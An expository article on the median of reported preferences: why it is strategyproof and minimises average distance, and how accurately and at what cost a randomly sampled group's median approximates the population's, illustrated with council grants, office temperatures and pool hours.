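A planner who knows only the peaks doesn't know how people compare options on opposite sides of their peaks. Nakada and Yoshimura therefore call a rule peak-robust if no option it rejects beats an option it selects under any single-peaked preferences consistent with the reported peaks. For the parish council's library grant, choosing the average peak of £44,000 fails this test, because £30,000 beats £44,000 under any such preferences.

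For rules that select one option, peak-robustness directly implies the median, which beats every other option. The theorem is harder because Nakada and Yoshimura let a rule return several options, and a rule that returns the whole line is trivially peak-robust because it rejects nothing. They therefore also require efficiency and "tail invariance", meaning that changing only the lowest and highest peaks never affects the result. With an odd number of voters, the median is the only rule that meets all three conditions.

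More rules qualify if the planner rules out an option only when it would lose to a rejected one under every preference consistent with the peaks. This weaker test, together with some further conditions, leads to quantile rules, which return every option between two places in the ranking of peaks. One such rule would return every grant from the second-lowest peak to the second-highest, which is £20,000 to £60,000 for the parish council.

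A strategyproof rule may not be robust in this sense. Placing six phantoms at 22 °C gives the office a strategyproof rule, but the rule keeps the room at 22 even when four of the seven people prefer 21.

### Reports from a random sample

Now suppose a lottery draws k people and the group adopts the median of their reported peaks. The outcome is still the median of a fixed set of reports, so the proof for Femi shows that no drawn voter can gain by misreporting. People who aren't drawn don't report a peak, so they have nothing to misreport. If k = 1, the drawn voter gets their own peak by reporting it truthfully.

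The result also holds if everyone reports before the lottery picks which k reports to count. If the lottery picks three of the seven office reports, 20 of the 35 possible draws leave Femi out, and in those her report makes no difference. In the other 15, an honest report does at least as well for her as any lie. So she can't gain by lying before the draw either, however she feels about risk.

Voters can, however, gain from a pact made before the draw. Suppose the manager will count only one report, drawn at random, and a person's discomfort equals the square of the distance from their peak. Ben (19) and Elif (23) could agree to both report 21. If the manager draws one of their two reports, each has a discomfort of 4, whereas honest reports would give each an even chance of 0 or 16, an average of 8. The pact is fragile, because each would do still better by secretly reporting the truth.

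The draw must also not depend on the reports. Suppose the manager wants a balanced panel and draws one person from those who report less than 20, one from those who report 20 to 23, and one from those who report more. The middle person always comes from the middle group, so the outcome is 20, 21 or 23 with equal chances. If Femi reports 23 instead of 25, she joins the middle group, and the chance of 23 rises from a third to a half. Weights that depend on the reports can create the same incentive to misreport.

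## In what sense is the median the best outcome for the population?

The median voter theorem is about winning votes, and a group can vote for something that does it more harm than good. To call the median the "best" outcome, we need a measure of how well an outcome suits the whole population. The usual measure is social cost, the average distance between the outcome and everybody's peak. The parish council's five peaks are £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £60,000 and £100,000. A library grant at the median, £30,000, is £130,000 away from them in total, so its social cost is £26,000. A grant at the average peak, £44,000, has a higher social cost of £28,800.

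The median minimizes social cost, the total distance between the voters and the outcome. Hanley, Joseph and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Median as the Minimum-Deviation Location*, describe a question for statistics students about where to wait for the next of three lifts, unevenly spaced along a wall. Waiting at the middle lift gives the shortest average walk, though many students would stand at the average position. Anyone who steps away from the middle lift moves away from two lifts and towards only one.

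### Pairing people from the two ends

In *A Simple Noncalculus Proof That the Median Minimizes the Sum*, Schwertman, Gilks and Cameron prove the general result by pairing the lowest value with the highest and working inwards. Here is the proof for the parish council.

1. The lowest and highest peaks are £10,000 and £100,000. For any grant between them, the two distances add up to £90,000. For a grant outside that range, they add up to more.
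2. The next pair is £20,000 and £60,000. Their distances add up to £40,000 if the grant lies between them, and to more otherwise.
3. The member with a peak of £30,000 is left over, and only a grant of £30,000 brings that member's distance to zero.

The median lies between the two peaks in each pair, so it gives the smallest possible total distance for both pairs and for the member left over. The same argument works for larger groups, which have more pairs. With an even number of people, nobody is left over, and every point between the two middle peaks has the lowest social cost. These points are also the weak Condorcet winners.

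### A yes-or-no vote at every cut point

The cut points give a second proof, along with formulas for how far any outcome is from the members' peaks. A member with a peak of £60,000 wants the grant to be above every cut point lower than that. If the council settles on £44,000, this member wants the grant to be on the other side of every cut point from £44,000 to £60,000. That stretch is £16,000 long, the same as the distance between the grant and the member's peak.

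So we can find the social cost of an outcome y by taking the share of the population on the wrong side at each cut point and adding up these shares along the line. At a cut point t below y, the people on the wrong side are those with peaks at or below t, a share F(t). Above y, they are those with peaks above t, a share 1 − F(t). This gives

social cost of y = ∫ F(t) dt over all t below y + ∫ [1 − F(t)] dt over all t above y.

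At any one cut point, the share on the wrong side can't be lower than the smaller of F(t) and 1 − F(t), and an outcome achieves this only by siding with the majority. The median sides with the majority at every cut point. The lowest possible social cost is therefore

social cost of m = ∫ min[F(t), 1 − F(t)] dt over the whole line.

For the parish council, the integral has four parts.

| Cut points | Members who want more | Members who want less | Contribution to the lowest social cost |
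|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 to £20,000 | 4 | 1 | £10,000 × 1/5 = £2,000 |
| £20,000 to £30,000 | 3 | 2 | £10,000 × 2/5 = £4,000 |
| £30,000 to £60,000 | 2 | 3 | £30,000 × 2/5 = £12,000 |
| £60,000 to £100,000 | 1 | 4 | £40,000 × 1/5 = £8,000 |

The total is £26,000, as before. Between £30,000 and £44,000, a grant of £44,000 goes against the majority because it puts three members on the wrong side instead of two. That adds £14,000 × 1/5, or £2,800.

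Since the median wins at each cut point separately, it remains the best outcome when some stretches of the line matter more than others, as long as the weighting is the same for everyone. For example, if the office measured distance in heating bills instead of degrees, 21 °C would still have the lowest social cost. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proves a version of this for forecasts, where the cost of an error is a weighted sum of yes-or-no mistakes. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) also gives the converse, that distances on a rescaled line are, apart from technicalities, the only costs for which the median is best whatever the distribution. Squared distance makes the average the best choice instead.

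### The cost of missing the median

If the outcome moves up a short step from y, it gets further from a share F(y) of the population and closer to the other 1 − F(y). So the social cost rises at the rate 2F(y) − 1, a result that Segers (2014), in *On the asymptotic distribution of the mean absolute deviation about the mean*, credits to Muñoz-Pérez and Sánchez-Gómez. Adding up these changes from the median to y gives the excess cost, which is the social cost of y minus the lowest possible social cost:

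excess cost of y = ∫ [2F(t) − 1] dt from t = m to t = y.

The formula also works when y is below m.

Suppose the population's peaks are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that F(t) = t and m = 1/2. The lowest social cost is the area under the smaller of t and 1 − t, which is a triangle with base 1, height 1/2 and area 1/4. The excess cost is the integral of 2t − 1 from 1/2 to y, which is (y − 1/2)². Altogether,

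social cost of y = 1/4 + (y − 1/2)².

An outcome of 0.6 is on average 0.26 from people's preferred points, only 4% farther than the median. At either end of the line, the average distance is 0.5, twice the minimum. Missing the median slightly adds little to the average distance because the population is almost evenly split at points near the median. At 0.55, for example, 55% of people want a lower outcome and 45% want a higher one, so a small move up increases the average distance by only about 10% of the size of the move.

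*Sampling and Optimal Preference Elicitation in Simple Mechanisms* (Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos, 2022) gives an upper bound on the social cost of an outcome y that holds for every population. Suppose y is above the median m and a share 1/2 + ε of the peaks lie below y. At each cut point between m and y, y puts at most 1/2 + ε of the people on the wrong side, while m puts at least 1/2 − ε there. At all other cut points, y and m put the same share on the wrong side. So the social cost of y is at most (1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε) times the minimum, or 1.5 times if 60% of the peaks lie below y. The cost is exactly 1.5 times the minimum when 60% of the peaks are at one point, 40% are at another, and the outcome is the smaller group's point.

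Distance from the median can therefore be a poor measure of harm. Suppose 51 people want a swimming pool to open at noon and 50 want it to open at 8. If one person changes sides, the median moves from noon to 8. But if the pool still opened at noon, the average gap between people's preferred time and the opening time would be only 4/101 of an hour, or about two and a half minutes, larger than if it opened at 8. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (Cohensius, Manor and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the population's median is the best outcome and measures the loss by the squared distance from it. On that measure, a four-hour error counts the same whether the population is split 51 to 50 or 100 to 1.

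### When some people care more than others

Social cost treats one unit of distance as equally bad for everyone. Suppose 51 regulars want a bar to close at midnight, and 50 neighbours want it to close at 10. Each regular would pay £2 to avoid losing an hour at the bar, while each neighbour would pay £20 to avoid an hour of noise. The median is midnight, because the regulars have a majority of one. Closing then costs the neighbours £40 each, or £2,000 in total, which is almost ten times the £204 that closing at 10 would cost the regulars.

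The pairing argument still works if we count a neighbour as twenty people who would each pay £1 an hour, and a regular as two. The best outcome is then the median of this enlarged group, which is 10 o'clock. In a large population, the ordinary median minimises the weighted total only when people above it care as much, on average, as people below it, though individuals can differ widely. A planner who has no reason to think either half cares more can still expect the median to do best.

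Sometimes there is such a reason. The parish councillors might judge a grant by its percentage error from the figure they want, so that £10,000 too much is a 100% error for the member who wants £10,000 and a 10% error for the one who wants £100,000. Members who want smaller grants then care more about each pound. In Gneiting's analysis of percentage errors, the best choice is the median after weighting each value by one divided by its size. For the council, that is £20,000 instead of £30,000.

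It can also matter whether the outcome is too high or too low. If everyone in the office found a degree too warm twice as bad as a degree too cold, the best setting would be the point with a third of the peaks below it. Among the seven people that is Chloe's peak, 20 °C. A group may also care most about its worst-off member. Hanley and colleagues note that someone choosing a site for a fire station might want to minimise the greatest distance. With that aim, the council would choose £55,000, halfway between its lowest and highest peaks. No member would then be more than £45,000 from their peak, whereas under the median one member is £70,000 away.

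Vote counts don't measure how much people care. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) considers a vote between a status quo and a proposal, with each person's welfare measured from 0 to 1. In one example, the proposal would give every person either 0 or 1, and the status quo gives everyone something in between. If 60% vote for the proposal, its average welfare is 0.6, but the vote would be the same whether the status quo's average was 0.5 or 0.9.

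Manski suggests measuring welfare under the status quo first. If it is 0.8 for everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, and 60% want change, average welfare under the proposal could be between 0.48 and 0.92. Adopting the proposal could therefore lower average welfare by up to 0.32, while rejecting it could miss a gain of at most 0.12. A planner who wants to minimize the larger of these two amounts would reject the proposal unless more than 80% supported it.

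Voluntary voting might solve part of the problem. Manski quotes the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in 1977 that people who are less affected by a decision are less likely to vote or to persuade others. But a lottery that drew voters at random and got all of them to vote would remove this effect.

### When the majority's choice maximises welfare

Pivato (2014) works out when majority voting and total welfare agree in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*. For options a and b, take each person's welfare from a minus their welfare from b. Most people prefer a if the median of these differences is positive, and a gives more total welfare if their average is positive. Pivato proves that if the median and the average have the same sign for every pair of options, a Condorcet winner exists and has the highest total welfare. The bar does not meet this condition. Midnight is worth £4 more than 10 o'clock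 to 51 people and £40 less to the other 50, so the median difference is plus £4 and the average is about minus £18.

Several conditions guarantee that the signs agree, or make it very likely.

- **A large gap in welfare.** A median is never more than one standard deviation from the average, so the signs agree if the average difference is larger than the standard deviation. In the bar, the standard deviation is £22.
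- **A large population with well-behaved preferences.** Suppose each person's welfare levels are an independent draw from a distribution in which the signs agree, such as a normal distribution. The chance of a mismatch then shrinks as the population grows. Pivato gives an illustration with seven options and 10,000 voters in which the chance is at most 2.5%.
- **Symmetric peaks.** Suppose people's peaks are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, and everyone's welfare falls with distance in the same way, faster and faster. In a large population, the option nearest the centre will then almost certainly win the vote and maximise welfare.

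A larger population doesn't help if the signs disagree in the distribution itself, so a city with 51% regulars and 49% neighbours has the same problem as the village. Pivato accepts that whether a real society meets the conditions is an empirical question, and proposes surveying a representative sample about how much people care before relying on a majority vote.

The median can be the best outcome even when Pivato's full condition fails. If all five councillors care equally about each pound, a grant of £15,000 beats one of £47,000 by three votes to two, although its social cost is higher (£31,000 against £29,400). Majority voting and social cost rank this pair differently, but the median, £30,000, still beats both grants and has the lowest social cost. The mismatch would matter only if £30,000 were not an option.

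A majority can vote against a public good that is worth more than it costs. Suppose an extra hour of street lighting costs each of three households £10, and they value it at £5, £8 and £40. It is worth £53 in total and costs £30, but two of the three vote against it. The third household could pay the others to agree, and all three would gain. H. R. Bowen showed that majority voting supplies an efficient amount if everyone pays the same share and the values people put on an extra unit are symmetrically distributed, because the median value is then also the average (Bergstrom 1981, *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?*). But incomes are usually skewed, and Bergstrom notes that an asymmetric income distribution can make majority voting inefficient even when everyone has the same preferences and pays the same share.

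### What rankings alone can support

We can defend the median without comparing one person's loss with another's, because it is efficient. For the parish council, though, so is every other grant from £10,000 to £100,000. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) extends efficiency to groups in which some people don't care about the outcome. An efficient outcome then has to lie between the lowest and highest peaks of the people who do care.

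Majority support is a more demanding test, and the median voter theorem shows that the median passes it. *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* (2025) notes that the median is the only phantom voter rule that always adopts an option when more than half of the voters like it best. To prove this for the office, suppose four people report the lowest temperature on the scale and three report the highest. The rule must then choose the lowest. If the numbers are reversed, it must choose the highest. Only the rule with three phantoms at each end does both, and that rule is the plain median.

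At every cut point, the median puts no more people on the wrong side than any other outcome would. Checking this takes only the order of the options and a count of the peaks, with no measure of distance.

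## How far does the median of a random sample fall from the population's median?

The sample median's error can be measured in percentiles or as a distance on the line. The percentile error depends almost entirely on how many voters the lottery draws, while the distance also depends on how many people have peaks near the median. Suppose 51% of a large town want the swimming pool to open at noon and 49% want it to open at 8. A sample median of 8 is four hours from the population median, but when the town is ordered by peak, the nearest person who wants 8 is only one percentile point from the middle.

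### The percentile of the sample median

Suppose we rank a large population by peak, breaking ties at random, and give each person a percentile from 0 to 1 according to their rank. A randomly drawn person's percentile is then uniform between 0 and 1, however the peaks are distributed. In a sample of k voters, the voter with the middle peak also has the middle percentile, so the sample median's percentile is the median of k uniform draws.

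Write k = 2r + 1, so that r voters are on each side of the middle one. For the middle percentile to fall in a short interval of width h around u, one voter must land in the interval, r voters below it and r above it. A given voter does these things with probabilities h, u and 1 − u, and there are k!/(r!·r!) ways to share out the roles. The density of the middle percentile is therefore

k!/(r!·r!) · uʳ(1 − u)ʳ.

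This is the Beta(r + 1, r + 1) distribution. Its mean is 1/2 and its standard deviation is 1/(2√(k + 2)).

| Voters drawn | Standard deviation, in percentile points | Chance of landing between the 40th and 60th percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9 | 20% |
| 3 | 22.4 | 30% |
| 11 | 13.9 | 51% |
| 101 | 4.9 | 96% |
| 1,001 | 1.6 | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from the yes-or-no votes at each cut point t. The sample median is at or below t exactly when at least r + 1 of the k voters have peaks at or below t, and each voter has such a peak with probability F(t). With three voters, the chance that the sample median is at or below the population's 40th percentile is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. The same calculation gives the exact distribution of the sample median for any population on the line.

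The formula doesn't include population size, so a sample of 101 voters is as accurate for a country of 60 million as for a town of 60,000. Halving the error takes about four times as many voters. A sample needs about 380 voters for a 95% chance that its median is within five percentile points of the population's median, and about 9,600 to be within one point. Cohensius and colleagues cite an argument that a "random democracy" needs more than 1,000 representatives to work well. With 1,001 voters, the sample median is within about three percentile points of the population's median 95% of the time.

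### Drawing from a small group

Independent draws can pick the same person twice. That hardly ever happens in a city, but it matters in a committee, where a lottery would normally draw different people. Suppose the group has 2q + 1 members. The sample median belongs to the person i places above the population median if the lottery draws that person, r of the q − i people above them, and r of the q + i people below them. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b people from a, Anagnostides and colleagues give the probability as

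C(q − i, r) · C(q + i, r) / C(2q + 1, 2r + 1),

where a negative i means a place below the median.

Suppose three of the parish council's five members, drawn by lot, decide the library grant. Here q = 2 and r = 1, and there are ten possible draws. The council's median member is the middle of the three with probability 2 × 2/10 = 0.4, and each neighbour with probability 1 × 3/10 = 0.3. The two outermost members can never be in the middle. So the grant is £30,000 with probability 0.4, and £20,000 or £60,000 with probability 0.3 each. If the council put each name back before drawing the next, the chance of £30,000 would fall to about 0.3, and the two extreme grants would each have a chance of about 0.1.

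*The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement* (O'Neill, 2022) gives the variance of the sample median's place in a group of N people, k of whom vote, as (N + 1)(N − k)/(4(k + 2)). For the council, the variance is 0.6, so the standard deviation is about three quarters of a place. Both are zero when everyone votes. On a scale where places run from 0 to 1, drawing different people gives a standard deviation √((N − k)/(N + 1)) times that of independent draws. This lowers the standard deviation by only 5% even if 1,001 people out of 10,000 vote.

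Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit theorem for a fixed sample size and a growing population. They measure the sample median's place by t = i/q, which runs from −1 for the lowest peak to 1 for the highest, with 0 at the population median. The distribution of t approaches the density

(2r + 1)!/((r!)² · 2²ʳ⁺¹) · (1 − t²)ʳ.

In a large population, C(q + i, r) is close to (q + i)ʳ/r!, so the product of the two factors in the exact formula is nearly proportional to (q² − i²)ʳ, and hence to (1 − t²)ʳ. With a sample of three voters, the density is ¾(1 − t²). Substituting t = 2u − 1 turns the density back into the beta distribution.

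The limit is accurate even for quite small populations if the sample is a small part of the population. When 21 people vote from a group of 201, the exact and limiting probabilities of any set of places differ by at most 4.7 percentage points. When 21 vote from a group of 10,001, they differ by less than 0.1 points. If 101 of the 201 people vote, the gap can reach 33 points, because a sample of half the group is much more accurate than in the limit.

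### From percentile to position on the line

Near the median, F rises with slope f(m), so one percentile point covers a distance of about 0.01/f(m) on the line. Dividing the percentile error by f(m) gives the error in position. In a large sample, the sample median is approximately normal around m, with

variance ≈ 1/(4 k f(m)²).

Cohensius and colleagues credit this formula to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Ferguson, in *Asymptotic Joint Distribution of Sample Mean and a Sample Quantile*, derives a general version by writing the sample median as the inverse of F at a random percentile and replacing the inverse with its tangent at 1/2, which has slope 1/f(m). The argument requires a density that is continuous and positive at the median.

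Populations with the same spread can have quite different densities at the median. The four towns below all have a median preferred temperature of 21 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and each draws 101 voters at random.

| Distribution of peaks | Share of people per degree at the median | Standard deviation of the sample median |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 14% | 0.34 °C |
| Normal | 20% | 0.25 °C |
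| Logistic (slightly more pointed than normal) | 23% | 0.22 °C |
| Double exponential (a sharp point at the median) | 35% | 0.14 °C |

The uniform town would need six times as many voters to match the double exponential one.

A large sample may have to meet as several panels. Results in Knight and Bassett's *Second order improvements of sample quantiles using subsamples* imply that, in large samples, averaging the medians of three equal panels is as accurate as taking the median of the whole sample. But averaging sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting. Taking the median of the three panel medians is strategyproof, though its standard deviation is about 16% higher.

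### When few people have peaks near the median

Laplace's formula gives an infinite variance if f(m) is zero. The actual error is finite, but it shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Suppose a town's preferred temperatures range from 17 to 25 °C, and their density is zero at the median, 21 °C, and grows with the square of the distance from it. If the sample median's percentile is off by one standard deviation, the outcome is 1.8 °C from the town's median with 101 voters and 1.3 °C with 1,001. If the preferred temperatures were spread uniformly over the same range, the errors would be 0.4 °C and 0.1 °C.

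*Limiting Distributions for L1 Regression Estimators Under General Conditions* (Knight, 1998) gives the general pattern. If the difference between F and 1/2 grows like the distance from the median raised to the power α, halving the error takes 4^α times as many voters. That is four times as many for an ordinary population, where α = 1, and 64 times as many for the town with few people near 21, where α = 3. When α is above 1, the sample median's distribution has two peaks, one on each side of the population median. In one of Knight's examples, the density falls so quickly towards the median that halving the error requires squaring the number of voters.

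The sample median tends to fall closer to the population's median when many people share the median position, as can happen when people choose round numbers. If 30% of a town want exactly 21 °C, 35% want it cooler and 35% want it warmer, the median of a random sample of 101 people is exactly 21 °C in more than 99% of draws.

The worst case is a population with an empty gap in the middle. If voters form two camps, the median of an odd sample is always at one camp or the other, and it is at the smaller camp whenever that camp has a majority of the sample. The table gives the chance of this.

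| Share in the smaller camp | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When voters split 55% to 45% between two positions, the median of a large enough sample almost always equals the population's median. When they split evenly, the sample median keeps varying between the two positions however large the sample is, as Jentsch and Leucht (2014) show with a fair coin in *Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data*. If half the town wants the pool to open at 8 and half at noon, an odd sample of any size is equally likely to choose either time. The percentile error still shrinks as the sample grows, but even a small shift across the 50th percentile changes the opening time by four hours. The two times are equally good for the town as a whole, so this instability does it no harm.

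If the organisers keep adding voters to the same sample, the result goes back and forth. *Estimation of Non-Unique Quantiles* (Feldman and Tucker, 1966) studied this oscillation and a way to stop it, which is to average every pair of reported peaks and take the median of the averages. If the population is symmetric, the result of this method converges to the centre of the gap. For the pool, about half the pairs combine an 8 with a noon, so the result would settle at 10 o'clock. Moulin's theorem implies that the method isn't strategyproof, since its outcome can be the average of two reports.

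The bootstrap, a common way to check a result's stability, fails in the same situation. It draws new samples of the same size from the original sample, putting each voter back after every draw, and counts how often the median changes. Jentsch and Leucht prove that with an even split and large samples, the share of new samples that favour 8 o'clock is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. One organiser might find that 8 wins in 95% of the new samples and another that it wins in 10%, although the true chance is 50% for both. Drawing much smaller new samples, such as 464 voters from an original 10,000, fixes the problem.

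### Skewed populations

The percentile error is symmetric, so the median of a sample with an odd number of voters is as likely to fall above the population median as below it. But if the peaks are more spread out on one side, errors on that side are larger, and the sample median falls to that side on average. The parish council's lottery is as likely to choose a grant of £20,000, which is £10,000 too low, as one of £60,000, which is £30,000 too high. The average grant is £36,000, compared with a median of £30,000.

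Rousselet and Wilcox (2020), in *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions*, measured the sample median's bias by simulation, repeating work Miller published in 1988. One of their populations resembles human reaction times, with a long tail of slow responses and a median of 509 milliseconds. Across 10,000 samples of each size, the sample median was too high by an average of 41 milliseconds with four observations, 18 with ten and 1 with a hundred. Laplace's formula gives the sample median a standard deviation of roughly 95 milliseconds for ten observations and 30 for a hundred. The bias is therefore much smaller than the random error and shrinks faster as the sample grows.

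Rousselet and Wilcox remove almost all of the bias by estimating it with the bootstrap and subtracting that estimate. The correction works on average but can be badly wrong for a single sample, so a group that decides only once has little reason to use it. In one sample of ten observations, it moved the estimated median from 536 milliseconds to 349.

### Samples with an even number of voters

A sample with an even number of voters has two middle peaks, and the rule for choosing between them can shift the result. Cohensius and colleagues always take the lower one, which puts the outcome at the 45.5th percentile on average with ten voters and the 49.5th with a hundred. In a population split evenly into two camps, the lower camp then wins 62% of the time with ten voters and 54% with a hundred, according to Jentsch and Leucht's formula. Taking the midpoint removes this bias, but with a hundred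 voters from the two-camp population, the pool would open at 10 o'clock, nobody's preferred time, about 8% of the time. Voters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. Knight and Bassett note that the choice of rule stops mattering in large samples if the density at the median is positive.

Tossing a coin between the two middle peaks is strategyproof and favours neither side. It has the same effect as dropping one voter at random, because removing someone from the lower half makes the upper middle peak the median, and vice versa. With a coin toss, a sample of 100 is therefore exactly as accurate as a sample of 99.

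## How much does the population lose when a random sample decides?

When three of the parish council's five members are drawn by lot to set the library grant, the grant is £30,000 with probability 0.4, £20,000 with probability 0.3 and £60,000 with probability 0.3. The social costs of these grants are £26,000, £28,000 and £32,000 respectively, so the expected social cost is £28,400. That is £2,400, or 9%, more than the lowest possible social cost. A rule's cost ratio is its expected social cost divided by the lowest possible social cost, so the ratio here is about 1.09. If one member drawn by lot set the grant alone, the ratio would be 1.35.

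### Adding up the votes at the cut points

For any cut point t, let p = min(F(t), 1 − F(t)) be the share of the population on the smaller side. The sample median falls on that side exactly when a majority of the sample comes from it. Let G(p) be the chance of this when k voters are drawn independently. With three voters, for example, at least two must come from the smaller side, so G(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

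If the larger side wins the sample's vote, a share p of the population is on the wrong side of the cut point. If the smaller side wins, the share is 1 − p. The expected share is

p(1 − G(p)) + (1 − p)G(p) = p + (1 − 2p)G(p).

The first term, p, is unavoidable, because even the population median leaves that many people on the wrong side. The second term is the loss from sampling. It is the chance that the smaller side wins, multiplied by the margin by which the population outnumbers it. Adding up these losses along the line gives

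expected excess cost = ∫ (1 − 2p)G(p) dt over the whole line,

where p changes with t. The council draws three different people from a group of five, so its G comes from counting draws, but the formula is otherwise the same. A member who is alone on one side of a cut point can't win a majority of three, so only the cut points from £20,000 to £60,000 matter. There the council splits three to two, the two win in 3 of the 10 possible draws, and the margin is one fifth of the council. The excess cost is £40,000 × 0.3 × 1/5 = £2,400, as before.

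For a single yes-or-no vote, the cost ratio is 1 + (1 − 2p)G(p)/p. The table shows this ratio for a sample of 101.

| Share on the smaller side | Chance that it wins | Extra cost if it wins | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.01% | 133% | under 0.02% |
| 40% | 2% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 45% | 16% | 22% | 3.5% |
| 46% | 21% | 17% | 3.6% |
| 49% | 42% | 4% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

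A random sample often gets the majority wrong only when the population is nearly evenly divided, and the population then loses little from the mistake. Mistakes that would cause a large loss almost never happen.

### Why two camps are the worst case

The formula also shows which population loses the most from sampling. Let M be the largest value of (1 − 2p)G(p)/p for p up to one half.

1. At every cut point, the loss from sampling, (1 − 2p)G(p), is at most M times p.
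2. Adding up along the line, the expected excess cost is at most M times ∫ p dt.
3. That integral is the lowest possible social cost, so the cost ratio is at most 1 + M for every population.
4. In a two-camp population, p is the same at every cut point between the camps, and zero everywhere else. If the smaller camp has the share at which (1 − 2p)G(p)/p reaches M, the cost ratio is exactly 1 + M.

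The cost ratio of any population is a weighted average of the ratios at its cut points, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Spreading people out along the line mixes cut points where sampling does badly with cut points where it does well.

With one voter, G(p) = p, so the ratio is 2 − 2p. It approaches 2 as the smaller camp shrinks, because a voter from a tiny camp is rarely drawn but, when drawn, imposes an outcome that nearly everyone dislikes. With three voters, the ratio is 1 + p(3 − 2p)(1 − 2p), which reaches its maximum of 1.316 when the smaller camp has 22.6% of the population.

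Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020) derived these two values in *Representative Committees of Peers* for a different problem, in which a random committee decides unrelated yes-or-no issues by majority vote and a person's cost is the number of issues on which they disagree with the outcome. They prove that the worst ratio is the same for any number of issues, because a population's ratio over many issues is never worse than its ratio on the worst one. The same reasoning applies to the line, with the cut points as the issues.

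The two-camp result also appears in research on inventories. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing the demand. If ordering a unit too many costs as much as ordering one too few, the best order is the median of demand, and a seller who has only k past observations can order their median. Demand corresponds to the population's peaks, and the past observations correspond to the voters. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021) proved in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?* that a two-point distribution is the worst case for every sample size. A long tail can put the sample median far off, but it also raises the lowest possible cost, which is the denominator of the ratio.

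They also give a condition under which a rule has the lowest worst-case ratio. The rule must pick a fixed place in the ranking of the sample, or randomise between two neighbouring places, and do equally badly whether the smaller camp is at the low end or the high end. With an odd number of voters, three or more, the median meets this condition by symmetry, so no rule that uses only the k sampled peaks has a lower worst-case ratio. A rule with more information, such as how many people outside the sample have peaks near each sampled voter's, can do better.

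With an even number of voters, the rule's symmetry depends on how it chooses between the two middle peaks. If it always takes the lower one, the worst-case ratio with two voters is 3, compared with 2 for a single voter, because a tiny group at the low end gets its outcome if either voter belongs to it. With four voters the ratio is 1.54, compared with 1.32 for three. Besbes and Mouchtaki found that an extra observation can also make the worst case worse for other quantiles. Tossing a coin between the two middle peaks prevents this for the median, because an even sample then performs exactly like a sample with one voter fewer.

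### The worst case in a large sample

For large k, the normal approximation gives a simple formula. The number of voters from the smaller camp has mean kp and a standard deviation of about √k/2 when p is near one half. Write the smaller camp's share as p = 1/2 − z/(2√k), so that the camp is z standard deviations short of half the sample on average. Then:

- the chance that it wins is about 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function;
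- the extra cost if it wins is (1 − 2p)/p, which is about 2z/√k;
- the expected extra cost is therefore about 2z(1 − Φ(z))/√k.

The product z(1 − Φ(z)) is largest at z = 0.75, where it is 0.17. So the worst-case cost ratio is about

1 + 0.34/√k,

and the smaller camp in that worst case has a share of about 1/2 − 0.38/√k. With 1,001 voters, that is a split of about 49 to 51. The smaller camp wins roughly 22% of the draws, and each time the population pays about 5% more than it had to.

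Besbes and Mouchtaki prove that this constant is exact. For a rule that aims at the point with a share q of the population below it, their general formula gives 0.17/√(q(1 − q)), which is smallest at the median, where q = 1/2. If everyone in the office found a degree too warm twice as bad as a degree too cold, the best setting would have a third of the peaks below it, and the constant would rise only from 0.34 to 0.36.

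Meir and colleagues had proved an upper bound on the ratio of 1 + 3.64/√k. Their lower bound, for a population much larger than the square of the sample, is 1 + 2(Φ(−1) − 1/√k)/√k, which for large k is about 1 + 0.32/√k. The lower bound is close to the truth because its proof uses a camp one standard deviation short of half, and the best choice is 0.75 standard deviations. The upper bound's excess over 1 is about eleven times too large. A factor of three arises because the proof divides by p using only p ≥ 1/6, when the worst p is near 1/2. The rest comes from bounding the chance of a wrong majority with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how likely a sample is to stray far from its average.

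These constants matter for planning. A town that wanted to lose at most 1% on average would need about 1,200 voters, but the upper bound alone would call for about 130,000. Earlier bounds in inventory theory were also loose. For a seller whose best order is the 70th percentile of demand, Besbes and Mouchtaki showed that 84 observations are enough for a worst-case loss of 5%, while the best earlier bound required 38,779.

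### Ordinary populations lose much less

In most populations, p changes along the line, and only a few cut points have the unlucky share. To find the excess cost, suppose the density f is positive and continuous at the median. A short distance from m, the population splits by a margin of 2f(m) times that distance, so an outcome y has an excess cost of about f(m)(y − m)². By Laplace's formula, the average of (y − m)² is about 1/(4k f(m)²). Multiplying the two gives

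expected excess cost ≈ 1/(4 k f(m)).

The population's loss shrinks like 1/k, where k is the number of voters sampled, so halving the loss takes twice as many voters. The error in the chosen position shrinks only like 1/√k, but the loss depends on the square of that error.

For peaks spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the cost ratio is exactly 1 + 1/(k + 2). The lowest possible cost is 1/4, and choosing y adds (y − 1/2)², which averages to the variance of the sample median, 1/(4(k + 2)). For a normal population with standard deviation σ, the density at the median is 1/(σ√(2π)) and the lowest cost is σ√(2/π), so the ratio is about 1 + π/(4k), or 1 + 0.785/k. For a double exponential population, it is about 1 + 0.5/k.

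Among populations whose density f is nowhere higher than at the median m, the uniform population loses the most relative to the lowest possible cost. In any such population, at least 1/2 − f(m)d of the people lie more than a distance d from m on each side. Adding this up over d on both sides shows that the lowest cost is at least 1/(4f(m)). So for a large sample, the ratio of expected cost to lowest cost is at most about 1 + 1/k.

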